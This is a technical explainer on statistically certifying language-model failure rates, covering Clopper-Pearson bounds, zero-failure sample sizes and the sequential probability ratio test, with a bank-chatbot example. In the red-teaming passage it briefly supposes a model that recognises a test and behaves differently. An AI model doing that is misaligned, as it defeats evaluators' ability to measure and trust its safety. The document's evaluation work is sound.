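# Sequential and adaptive sampling for certifying language models with fewer queries

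## What a statistical certificate claims and what each query costs

A statistical certificate for a language model is a statement, at a chosen confidence level, that the model fails on at most a given share of prompts from a defined distribution. An evaluator draws prompts at random from that distribution, judges the model's responses, and uses the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate at that confidence, all without access to the model's weights. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such certificates, give three reasons evaluators rely on sampling: methods that prove properties of a neural network from its weights do not scale to large language models, developers of proprietary models do not release the weights, and nobody can test every possible prompt.

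Sampling requires model calls, and a lower tolerated failure rate requires more of them. Statisticians can reduce the number by stopping as soon as the evidence suffices, spreading the prompts more effectively, or concentrating on prompts that are likely to cause failures. The difficulty is keeping the upper bound on the failure rate valid.

Suppose a bank wants to put a language model behind its customer chat, and the failure it fears is a response that discloses one customer's account details to someone else. The bank fixes a prompt distribution, say a uniform draw from an archive of past customer messages. The model answers at random, in the sense that the same message can produce different responses on different occasions. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) reads the message and the response and returns pass or fail. If X is the random message and Y the random response, the failure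 rate is

p = Pr[the judge fails (X, Y)] = E[q(X)],

where q(x) is the chance that a response to the particular message x fails. A rate of 1 in 1,000 can therefore come from one message in a thousand that always produces a disclosure, or from a small risk spread evenly over all messages. If the bank draws a new message for every query, the two cases produce exactly the same statistics.

The bank does not know p, but it wants to show with 95% confidence that p is at most a threshold ε of 1 in 1,000. This case is a convenient baseline for evaluating any method meant to save queries.

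### What 95% confidence guarantees

A certification procedure is a rule, fixed before any data are collected, for deciding from a set of verdicts whether to issue the certificate. Its false certification probability, α, is the largest chance of issuing the certificate when p is at or above ε. Confidence is 1 − α, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05.

The usual rule relies on the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on p that depends only on the number of failures in a fixed number of independent queries. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the true risk is at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted error. The evaluator certifies the model only when the limit is below ε. If p is ε or more, the evaluator can therefore issue a certificate only when the limit is below p, which happens with probability at most δ.

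In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulation to check whether the two-sided 95% interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time. For each of eleven true probabilities between 0 and 1, they generated 50 pass-or-fail results, computed the interval, and repeated this 1,000 times. At every value, the interval contained the true probability in more than 95% of the repetitions.

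The guarantee limits how often the procedure passes a bad model, which does not mean that a certified model has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold. Suppose 1,000 models apply for the bank's certificate, of which 900 have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 100 have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A procedure with α = 0.05 may pass 45 of the 900. If it also passes 74 of the 100 better models, which is about what a simple fixed-sample rule achieves, then 45 of the 119 certificates, or 38%, have gone to models that should not have them. The probability that a particular certified model meets the threshold therefore also depends on how common bad models were among the applicants.

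The 26 better models that were not certified illustrate the other error. The missed certification probability, β, is the chance of not certifying a model whose failure rate is at a specified better level, here 1 in 10,000. β is undefined until that level is specified. A rule that never certifies a model has α = 0 but is useless, so a claim to have saved queries means little unless both error probabilities are reported.

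A refused certificate is thus weak evidence of a bad model. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a system in which a small model answers alone when its stated confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question on. With a risk limit of 20%, Qwen2.5-14B received a certificate on the ARC question set and then showed a risk of 8.1% on test data. With a limit of 10%, no model received a certificate on any dataset, even though 8.1% is below that limit. The paper attributes this to the observed calibration errors and to the larger samples that strict guarantees require.

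Part of that cost comes from trying several candidates on the same data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a procedure that generates N candidate prompts for a judge model from training data and then certifies them on a separate labelled set. Because each candidate has its own chance of passing by luck, the procedure divides the permitted error among all N. An evaluator who tries twenty versions of a model and reports only the one that passed, without this correction, has no 95% certificate. (Notation differs between papers: in this one α stands for the risk threshold, and others write γ or δ for the error probability.)

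### Estimating, deciding and searching

People who test models for failures may be doing any of three jobs, and the jobs need very different numbers of queries.

One goal is to estimate the failure rate p to a given precision. For a rate near 1 in 1,000, estimating p to within a fifth of its value takes roughly 96,000 queries at 95% confidence, by the usual normal approximation. The bank only needs to decide whether p is below the threshold ε, and about 3,000 queries can settle that if none of them fails. The decision takes few queries when the true rate is far from ε. If a model fails one time in ten, a few dozen queries are enough to show that its rate is too high, without determining whether it is 9% or 11%.

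With random draws and a failure probability of p = 1/1,000, finding the first failure takes 1,000 queries on average. Rewriting prompts until one causes a failure may take far fewer, but those prompts are no longer random draws from the distribution, so the search shows only that a failure exists, not how often the model fails. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue that the existence of a failure is nearly worthless as a measure, because every model will produce catastrophic output somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, and models differ in how often this happens.

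The converse error is to treat an unsuccessful search as a certificate. An attacker who finds no failures has shown only that one search strategy didn't work, which doesn't bound p. Random sampling for a certificate can, however, also find failures. In *Lumos*, for example, the vision-language model Llava was shown a scene with a barrier across the road and asked whether the car needed to stop, and it answered that the road was clear.

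### How published certifiers work

In all three published systems described here, the evaluator specifies a distribution, draws a fixed number of independent samples from it, applies the judge to each result, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval. In *Lumos*, one line at the top of the program sets the error probability, the number of draws, and the type of bound, and the rest generates one random prompt and its verdict.

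What counts as one draw varies by study. In the *Lumos* driving tests, it is a rendered road scene with a question about it. In the counterfactual-bias study, it is a pair of prompts that differ only in the gender or race they mention, both preceded by the same random prefix, and the draw fails if the detector finds bias across the two responses. For Wang and colleagues, it is a conversation of five questions, and the draw fails if any reply reveals the harmful information the questions are meant to elicit.

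| Certifier | Draws per certificate | Calls to the target model | Narrowest interval reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, *Lumos*, driving scenes | 200 | 200 | 0.89 to 0.96 and 0.03 to 0.10 (correct answers) |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, counterfactual bias | 50 | 100 | 0.93 to 1.0 (unbiased responses, average) |
| Wang and colleagues, conversations | 50 | up to 250 | 0.000 to 0.071 (catastrophic responses, median) |

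The count of 200 may not apply to every test. Chaudhary and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.2% for one driving test, which would require 166.4 successes out of 200. That accuracy would fit 208 successes out of 250.

Draws must be independent of one another, but the steps within a single draw can adapt in any way. In one of the distributions that Wang and colleagues use, the sampler chooses each question based on the model's last reply. It is more likely to pick a question closer to the harmful goal after an answer, and a more distant one after a refusal. Each conversation still starts afresh, so the fifty verdicts remain independent. For the same reason, *Lumos* requires judges that carry nothing over from one call to the next and do not change during the run.

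The intervals in the conversation study are too wide to certify the bank's threshold. Even with no failures in 50 draws, the two-sided 95% interval extends to 0.071, which is 71 times the threshold, and no model could have done better in that study, however safe it was. A certificate needs only a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error on the upper end, but this lowers the figure only to 0.058. Wang and colleagues chose 50 draws as a compromise between cost and precision, having seen the bounds settle at about that number. For mid-range failure rates, however, the interval is still narrowing at that point. It is about 0.29 wide at 50 draws and would shrink to about 0.20 at 100.

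Fifty draws were enough for these studies because they were mostly designed to expose large risks, which only requires the lower end of the interval for the failure rate to be high. For DeepSeek-R1, on cybercrime scenarios with jailbreak text mixed in, the median interval ran from 0.721 to 0.935, and a hundred times more queries would not have changed the verdict. But *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end is zero when no failures turn up, which makes it useless in that case. A certificate of safety depends on the upper end, and 50 draws are too few to bring that low enough.

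Each of these intervals applies only to its own distribution. When *Lumos* asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, the model's probability of answering correctly was between 0.78 and 0.88 in fine weather and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain. The bank's certificate would likewise cover only the kinds of message in its archive, not messages from customers who have started to write differently. The judge's mistakes would also affect the certificate, and they can be frequent. In the counterfactual study, the bias detector for one of the two datasets agreed with human perception in 76% of cases.

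### What a query costs

Strictly speaking, a query is one call to the model under test. Each response also needs a verdict from a judge model or a person, and often from both, since somebody has to check the judge. The resources needed for querying and judging can differ by orders of magnitude. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues found that waiting for the target model took 99% of their computing time, but several of their judges were simple string-matching rules that required almost no computation.

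In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each of the bank's messages and each response is 500 tokens long, and a Haiku judge uses 1,500 input tokens, including its instructions, and 20 output tokens. One call to Opus, the target, then costs 1.2 cents, and one verdict costs 0.16 cents. For 3,000 queries, the target costs $36 and the judge $4.80, or half as much in batch mode, where results come back later. A person who needs two minutes per response would take 100 hours to label them all.

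At these prices, the bank has little need for a method that saves target calls, but it has good reason to save labels. Queries cost more when each one is a long task. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 costs $0.705, so 3,000 sessions would cost $2,115 and take 3,000 hours of running time. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 raises the number of queries a hundredfold, to about 300,000, and the sessions would then cost more than $200,000 for one certificate on one version of the model.

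Judging the responses can also cost more than generating them. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. With the bank's token counts, generating 3,000 responses with Luna costs $0.90, and judging them with Astra costs $48.

So a method can lower one kind of cost while leaving the others unchanged or even raising them. Stopping early reduces target calls, verdicts and labels together, but an evaluator who waits for each result before sending the next query loses the batch discount, which OpenAI also sets at half price for Astra. A cheap predictor that selects which finished responses a person should read saves labels but not target calls. A predictor that uses only the prompt can save target calls, because it runs before the model answers.

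## Sample sizes for fixed designs and the minimum for a failure-free record

The figure of about 3,000 queries for the bank's certificate comes from a short calculation. A model that fails with probability ε on each independent query passes n queries in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse model does so less often. If the evaluator certifies only models that pass all n queries, the false certification probability is therefore (1 − ε)^n. Keeping it at or below α requires

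(1 − ε)^n ≤ α, that is, n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is nearly ε, and ln 20 is 2.996, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/ε. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they often use it in the other direction, to conclude from n passes in a row that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Threshold ε | Queries at 95% confidence, all passed | Queries at 99% confidence, all passed | Rule of three (95%) |
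|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 300,000 |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents. It notes that the figure assumes independent trials and is not a universal recommendation.

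A threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many queries, but going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only 54% more, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/α. If the bank wants to certify four kinds of failure at once, with 95% confidence that all four certificates are right, it can divide the 5% by four. This raises the requirement from 2,995 clean queries to 4,380, and the same responses can be used for all four kinds if the judge checks each response for all of them. *RubricWorld* (2026), which improves the grading instructions of language-model graders, applies the zero-failure rule as a preliminary check. It classes a claim as unsupported when the sample is too small to establish the bound even with a perfect result.

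Many clean records fail this check at the bank's threshold. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) had language models translate plain English into a systems-modelling language and correct their output until a checker found no errors. All 604 cases succeeded, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, but that upper bound is five times the bank's threshold.

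*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If the items are independent draws, a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 12% chance of completing that suite without a failure. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 59%. A failure-free AdvBench run still supports an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate, and seven of the eight suites are large enough to certify a failure rate below 1 in 100.

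### When some queries fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the rule to records with failures. If x of n queries failed, the upper bound U is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) of C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n − k) = α,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. At any rate above U, a record this good would be less likely than α. With x = 0 only the term (1 − U)^n remains, so U = 1 − α^(1/n), and the condition U ≤ ε is the zero-failure rule again.

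*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a two-sided interval, whose upper end after n queries with no failures is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). With this interval, the bank would need 3,688 queries without a failure instead of 2,995.

The bound falls slowly while queries pass and jumps when one fails. After 2,995 passes it stands at 1 in 1,000. If query 2,996 fails, it rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. The evaluator can allow for this by choosing a larger sample from the start, with a fixed number of permitted failures:

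| Failures allowed | Queries needed (ε = 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence) | Highest permitted failure rate in the sample, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10,511 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 16,959 | 0.59 |
| 17 | 25,495 | 0.67 |

Allowing one failure adds 1,747 queries to the required sample, and allowing a second adds another 1,552. The increment falls towards 1,000 as more failures are allowed, which is the average number of queries per failure for a model at the threshold.

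An evaluator has to choose a row before testing begins. Suppose the bank plans for 2,995 queries, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. A model exactly at the threshold then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%, because it can pass at either sample size. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by reinforcement learning, publishes a similar table for a threshold of 5% at 90% confidence, where about 45 episodes without a failure suffice. It also suggests enlarging the sample only while certification still looks feasible. This is sound only if the bound remains valid at every point where the evaluator might stop, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

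### The price of the smallest design

The zero-failure design uses the fewest queries, but it rejects many models that meet the threshold. A model with failure rate p passes all n queries with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to α^(p/ε) when n is the minimum. With α = 0.05 and a threshold ε of 1 in 1,000, a model that fails once in 2,000 queries passes with probability of about √0.05, or 22%. To pass 90% of the time, a model would have to fail less than once in 28,000 queries, which is 1/28 of the threshold rate.

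A clean record also does little to distinguish such models from bad ones. After 2,995 passes, the evidence favours a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by about 4.5 to 1. Kaur calculates that it takes 4,602 clean queries to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

An evaluator who wants to pass good models reliably must fix two requirements. If c is the number of failures allowed and p₁ is the better failure rate at which a model ought to pass, then

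Pr[at most c failures in n queries, at rate ε] ≤ α, and
Pr[at most c failures in n queries, at rate p₁] ≥ 1 − β.

For each c, the first condition gives the smallest valid n, as in the table above, and the evaluator raises c until the second condition also holds. With β = 10% and p₁ at half the threshold, c = 16 requires 24,298 queries and passes the better model 89.0% of the time, while c = 17 requires 25,495 queries and passes it 90.4% of the time.

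| True failure rate | Chance of passing 2,995 queries without a failure | Smallest fixed design that passes the model at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 4,742 queries, 1 failure allowed |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 7,752 queries, 3 failures allowed |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 25,495 queries, 17 failures allowed |

Reliably certifying a model takes far more queries when its failure rate is just below the threshold than when it is far below. For a failure rate at four fifths of the threshold, the normal approximation gives a design of roughly 195,000 queries.

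For the bank, going from 2,995 to 25,495 queries raises the cost of Opus and its Haiku judge from about $41 to about $350. Labelling every response by hand would take 850 hours instead of 100. Anyone claiming that a method saves queries should therefore state which of these designs it improves on. A test that uses 15,000 queries saves many of them when the model fails at half the threshold rate, but uses far more than necessary when the model almost never fails.

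### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs over a million queries

Hoeffding's inequality is a general bound on the average of independent values between 0 and 1. It limits the probability that the observed failure rate falls short of the true rate by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Solving for t gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

observed rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

Even with no failures, Hoeffding's upper bound on the failure rate falls to ε only when n reaches ln(1/α) / (2ε²), which is 1,497,867 queries for the bank. The exact calculation requires 2,995. If the observed failure rate is half of ε, Hoeffding's inequality requires about six million queries.

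The difference comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of values between 0 and 1, including a fair coin toss, whose variance is 1/4. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries has a variance of p(1 − p), or about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller, so its observed rate varies much less than the inequality allows for. For a model at the threshold, the true probability of 2,995 passes in a row is 5%, but Hoeffding's inequality only bounds it at 99.4%.

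*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) explains that the width of a good confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the expected number of failures is around one. When failures are plentiful, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Hoeffding's interval always shrinks at this slower rate, so the stricter the threshold, the more extra samples it needs. With no observed failures, it needs about 50 times as many samples as a good interval at a threshold of 1 in 100, and about 50,000 times as many at 1 in 100,000.

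*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) builds a certification framework for AI regulation on Hoeffding's inequality. It calls the inequality "notoriously conservative" and warns that developers may retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. When verdicts are independent and pass-or-fail, developers can avoid this extra conservatism by using the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is tighter and gives the same guarantee from the same data. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when a judge returns graded scores, because the binomial calculation does not apply to them.

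### The randomized Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson bound also leaves some of the permitted error unused, because failures come in whole numbers. If the bank has paid for 4,000 queries, allowing one failure would certify a model at the threshold 9.1% of the time, above the permitted 5%, so the bank must allow none. The false certification probability is then 1.8%, leaving 3.2 percentage points unused. A model with half the threshold failure rate passes 13.5% of the time, down from 22% with 2,995 queries, because the extra queries give it more opportunities to fail.

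Voráček recovers the unused error with one random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The upper bound becomes the largest failure rate p that satisfies

Pr[fewer than x failures] + W · Pr[exactly x failures] > α,

with both probabilities calculated at p. In the bank's case, a model with no failures in 4,000 queries always gets its certificate, and a model with one failure gets it with a probability of 43%. The false certification probability rises to exactly 5%, and the chance of passing a model at half the threshold rises from 13.5% to 25%.

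Voráček developed the interval for randomized smoothing, a method that tests whether an image classifier's decision is stable by classifying many noisy copies of the image, usually 100,000. He proves that the interval contains the true value with probability exactly 1 − α, whatever that value is. He also proves that no other interval with the same confidence excludes wrong values more often. The second proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses.

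How much an evaluator gains from randomization depends on the sample size. In Voráček's experiments, the improvement is largest for success rates close to one, where the ordinary interval is most wasteful. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, for instance, the ordinary interval cannot exclude any success rate above about 0.93, even after a perfect record. But an evaluator who can choose n can pick a row of the table where the ordinary bound wastes almost none of the allowed error probability. At 2,995 queries, it uses 4.996 of the 5 percentage points allowed. For the design that passes a model at half the threshold 90% of the time, randomization saves less than 1% of the 25,495 queries.

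Randomization also means that two evaluators with identical records can reach different decisions. Worse, an evaluator who redraws W until it is small enough has no valid certificate, so the bank would have to draw W once, in a way outsiders can check, and record it before testing.

### The failure-free minimum

An evaluator who learns only whether each response passes, and assumes nothing about how failures are spread over prompts, cannot reduce the 2,995 queries by choosing prompts more cleverly or using a better stopping rule.

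The proof compares Model A, which never fails, with Model B, which fails on each response independently with probability ε, whatever the prompt. Model B's failure rate is therefore ε under every distribution of prompts, and a certificate for it would be false. The evaluator may use any rule to choose prompts and decide when to stop testing, including one that depends on every earlier verdict.

Suppose the rule certifies model A after n passes. When the evaluator applies it to model B, all n responses pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. As long as they pass, the evaluator has the same information as with model A, chooses the same prompts, and issues the certificate. The false certification probability is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n. It can be at most α only if

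n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − ε).

The zero-failure rule therefore sets a lower limit on the sample size of every design of this kind. The argument holds for any choice of prompts because that choice does not affect model B.

A randomized rule might sometimes certify model A sooner. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, proves a limit for such rules by the same comparison. In the bank's terms, the probability of certifying model A within n queries is at most α / (1 − ε)^n. After 2,000 clean queries this bound is 37%, which the randomized Clopper-Pearson interval achieves exactly.

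The average cannot fall below the minimum either, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show. Let N be the number of queries after which a rule certifies model A, which may vary with the coin tosses. By the argument above, the expected value of (1 − ε)^N is at most α. Because (1 − ε)^N is a convex function of N, Jensen's inequality makes its expected value at least (1 − ε) raised to the expected value of N. Hence

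E[N] ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − ε),

or 2,994.2 queries for the bank, less than one below the fixed design. The result covers every rule that is certain to certify a flawless model eventually.

For models that sometimes fail, *The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves a more general limit, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the denominator. This divergence is the average evidence one query gives against the hypothesis that the model is at the threshold. For a model with a failure rate of half the threshold, the limit is about 19,500 queries on average if the evaluator requires that such a model eventually be certified. The limit is lower if the evaluator accepts some missed certifications, and a test that stops early can then use fewer queries.

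Kaur calls it an open question whether adaptive testing could reduce the number of trials below the 1/ε scaling when harm is rare. The comparison with model B shows that it cannot unless the evaluator sees more than verdicts or makes assumptions.

### Ways round the minimum

One option is to assume that model B does not describe the model under test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that one parameter value accounted for about 82% of a small model's failures on a family of arithmetic problems. When failures are concentrated like this, sampling more heavily where they are common saves queries.

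In Kaur's example, the assumption is about the tester instead. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's replies, has a 90% chance of breaking any unsafe model. The chance that two independent campaigns both fail against an unsafe model is then at most 1%, which is enough for a certificate at 95% confidence. But the 90% has to come from trials on a model known to be unsafe, and it carries over only if the new model is no harder to break. The figure would not hold for a model that recognises the test and behaves differently. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

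Evidence beyond the verdicts can also reduce the required sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers ordinary software with a threshold of 1 in a billion, where sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs. If a formal proof covers all inputs except a share w, the evaluator needs to sample only that share, and the number of runs falls to w times the original figure. The bank could use this if it answered 90% of its messages from fixed templates that provably contain no account details. Disclosures could then come only from the other 10%, where a failure rate of 1 in 100 would keep the overall rate at 1 in 1,000. Certifying that rate takes 299 clean queries drawn from the 10%.

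Scoring each step of a task separately can reduce the number of tests even further, but it requires strong assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed tests in which an AI agent attempted a dangerous four-step task. The testers had started the agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and it never completed a step. If complete success requires passing all four steps in order, and the steps succeed independently, these 40 attempts put the chance of completing the whole task in one try below about 1 in 16,600 at 97.5% confidence. Testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 unsuccessful attempts to reach the same bound. The saving disappears if a common cause determines success on all the steps. An agent that can do either all four steps or none completes the whole task as often as it completes a single step, and 40 failed attempts are too few to show that this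 rate is below 1 in 16,600.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a model's token probabilities to add up the probabilities of the harmful responses that a search finds. The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, with no statistical error. It gives no upper bound, which a certificate may need, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

Finally, the evaluator can draw responses from a different model, such as a version of the original without safety training, and weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This can reveal failures even when they are spread evenly over all prompts, as in model B, because the altered model produces them more often. The method requires token probabilities from both models, and the weighted results do not follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson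 bound does not apply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* notes that earlier work with unsafe versions of models produced estimates with no theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

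## The sequential probability ratio test

With a fixed design that reliably passes a model at half the threshold rate, the bank must commit to 25,495 queries in advance. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets the evaluator weigh the evidence after every query and stop as soon as it is sufficient. The number of queries is then random, so savings have to be stated as averages.

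The test compares two exact failure rates, the threshold ε and a better rate p₁ at which a model ought to pass. After each query, the evaluator works out how much more probable the record so far would be at p₁ than at ε. The logarithm of that ratio, Λ, starts at zero. Each verdict changes it by a fixed amount:

a pass adds ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − ε)),
a failure adds ln(p₁ / ε), which is negative.

With ε at 1 in 1,000 and p₁ at 1 in 2,000, a pass adds 0.0005004 and a failure subtracts 0.693. One failure therefore cancels the evidence of about 1,385 passes.

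The evaluator issues the certificate when Λ reaches an upper limit, refuses it when Λ falls to a lower limit, and otherwise sends another query. Wald set the limits at

ln((1 − β) / α) and ln(β / (1 − α)),

which are 2.890 and −2.251 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.10.

These limits are approximations, and the upper one is slightly too low to keep the false certification probability within α. An upper limit of ln(1/α) does keep it within α. Every record that ends in a certificate is then at least 1/α times as probable at p₁ as at ε. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 at p₁, so they add up to at most α at ε. Wald's upper limit uses (1 − β)/α in place of 1/α, which assumes that the test misses exactly a share β of the better models. In practice, a failure usually takes Λ past the lower limit instead of exactly onto it, so the test misses fewer good models than planned and also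 passes more bad ones. With Wald's limits, the bank's false certification probability would be 5.1%.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, uses the limits ln(1/α) and −ln(1/β), which keep the two error rates within α and β. All the figures for the bank below use these limits, so the bank certifies when the record is 20 times as probable at p₁ as at ε, and refuses when it is a tenth as probable. Zhao and colleagues prove that a higher failure rate never raises the chance of a certificate, so the 5% bound on wrongly certifying a model also covers models worse than the threshold.

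### Expected number of queries

The test certifies a model after 5,987 queries if the model never fails, and each failure delays certification by about 1,386 queries. The test never refuses a model after only three failures, but it does if a fourth occurs within the first 943 queries.

The average length depends on how fast Λ drifts towards a limit. For a model at p₁, the average change per query is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p₁ from ε,

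KL(p₁ ‖ ε) = p₁ ln(p₁/ε) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − ε)),

or 0.0001536 for the bank. Wald showed that the expected total equals the expected number of queries times this average change. If Λ always stopped exactly on one of his limits, the expected number of queries at p₁ would be

[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / KL(p₁ ‖ ε),

which comes to 2.376 / 0.0001536, or about 15,500. The stricter limits raise the average to about 16,800. In exchange, the real error probabilities are 4.6% and 7.6% instead of 5% and 10%.

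| True failure rate | Chance of a certificate | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,987 |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6,950 |
| 1 in 5,000 | over 99.9% | 8,280 |
| 1 in 2,000 (p₁) | 92% | 16,800 |
| 1 in 1,386 | 46% | 21,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 (ε) | 4.6% | 11,900 |
| 1 in 200 | practically 0 | 860 |

(These averages treat failures as a Poisson process, which is accurate here to within about 0.1%.)

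The SPRT needs a third fewer queries than the fixed design of 25,495 for a model at half the threshold failure rate, and about three quarters fewer for a model that never fails. For bad models, the fixed design can also stop early, because the 18th failure rules out a certificate. With this rule, it stops after 3,600 queries on average for a model that fails 1 time in 200, and after about 17,900 for a model at the threshold. The SPRT needs 860 queries for the first model and 11,900 for the second.

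The bank may not save money on queries. At 1.36 cents per query for Opus and its Haiku judge, the sequential test's 16,800 queries cost about $228, compared with $347 for the fixed design. But only the fixed design qualifies for the batch discount, which lowers its cost to about $173. The sequential test does clearly reduce human labelling, from 850 hours to 560.

### What the optimality theorem covers

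Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the SPRT has the smallest expected number of queries at both of the rates for which it was designed, ε and p₁, among all sequential and fixed-sample tests whose error probabilities at those rates are no larger.

Zhao and colleagues give a lower bound that shows how much room is left. Any valid sequential test that certifies a model at p₁ with probability at least 1 − β needs, on average, at least

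kl(1 − β, α) / KL(p₁ ‖ ε)

queries for that model, where kl(1 − β, α) is the same divergence computed for the two probabilities of issuing a certificate. For the bank this is about 15,500 queries, the same number as Wald's approximation. (The limit of 19,500 in *The Certification Exponent* is higher because it allows no missed certifications.) If the bound is recomputed with the 4.6% and 7.6% that the bank's test really has, it rises to within 1% of the 16,800 queries the test uses. A cleverer stopping rule therefore has almost nothing left to gain at p₁, as long as the evaluator sees only verdicts from independent queries.

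The theorem does not cover other failure rates. For a model that never fails, the zero-failure rule needs 2,995 queries and the bank's SPRT needs 5,987, about twice as many. For a model that fails 1 time in 10,000, the SPRT averages 6,950 queries, although a fixed design of 4,742 would pass that model more than 90% of the time. The bank accepts these extra queries so that a model can still pass after failing, because a model that fails 1 time in 2,000 will usually fail at least once during the test.

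The average change in Λ is positive for good models and negative for bad ones. Between the two rates, at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,386, it is zero, so Λ has no trend and reaches one of the limits only through random variation. At this rate, the bank's test takes about 21,900 queries on average and certifies the model 46% of the time. The model meets the threshold, so certifying it would be correct, but α and β don't specify how often the test should do so.

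### Long runs and a maximum length

Some runs take far more than the average of 16,800 queries. After 25,495 queries, about one run in six is still undecided if the model's failure rate is p₁, and about three in ten are still undecided if it is 1 in 1,386. An evaluator with a fixed budget needs to know what happens if the budget runs out before the test reaches a decision.

The safe approach is to set a maximum number of queries in advance and refuse the certificate if Λ has not reached the upper limit by then. Truncating the test cannot raise the false certification probability, because it only removes certificates that would have come later. Zhao and colleagues use the same rule in their test, which stops without certifying when it has used up the available episodes. However, truncation can cause missed certifications. With a maximum of 25,495 queries, the bank's test would certify a model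 at p₁ less than 80% of the time, which is worse than the fixed design of that length. With a maximum of 50,000, only about 1.4% of runs remain undecided, and the chance of a certificate stays at about 91%.

The bank must therefore be prepared to run twice as many queries as the fixed design in order to use a third fewer on average. This trade is reasonable for an evaluator who certifies many models a year, but poor for someone with a single grant and a hard deadline. Certifying a model at the maximum number of queries because Λ is positive would add false certificates that the limits do not account for.

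### Choosing the better rate

The SPRT is most efficient only when the true failure rate is ε or p₁, so the choice of p₁ determines how many queries it saves. An evaluator who picks an unrealistic p₁ wastes queries or misses good models, but still certifies a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose p₁ before the test, because changing it after seeing the failures amounts to running several tests and reporting the most favourable one.

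| Better rate p₁ | Smallest fixed design with at least 90% chance of passing | SPRT, no failures | SPRT, average at p₁ | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,742 | 3,327 | 4,140 | 13% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7,752 | 3,743 | 5,570 | 28% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 25,495 | 5,987 | 16,800 | 34% |
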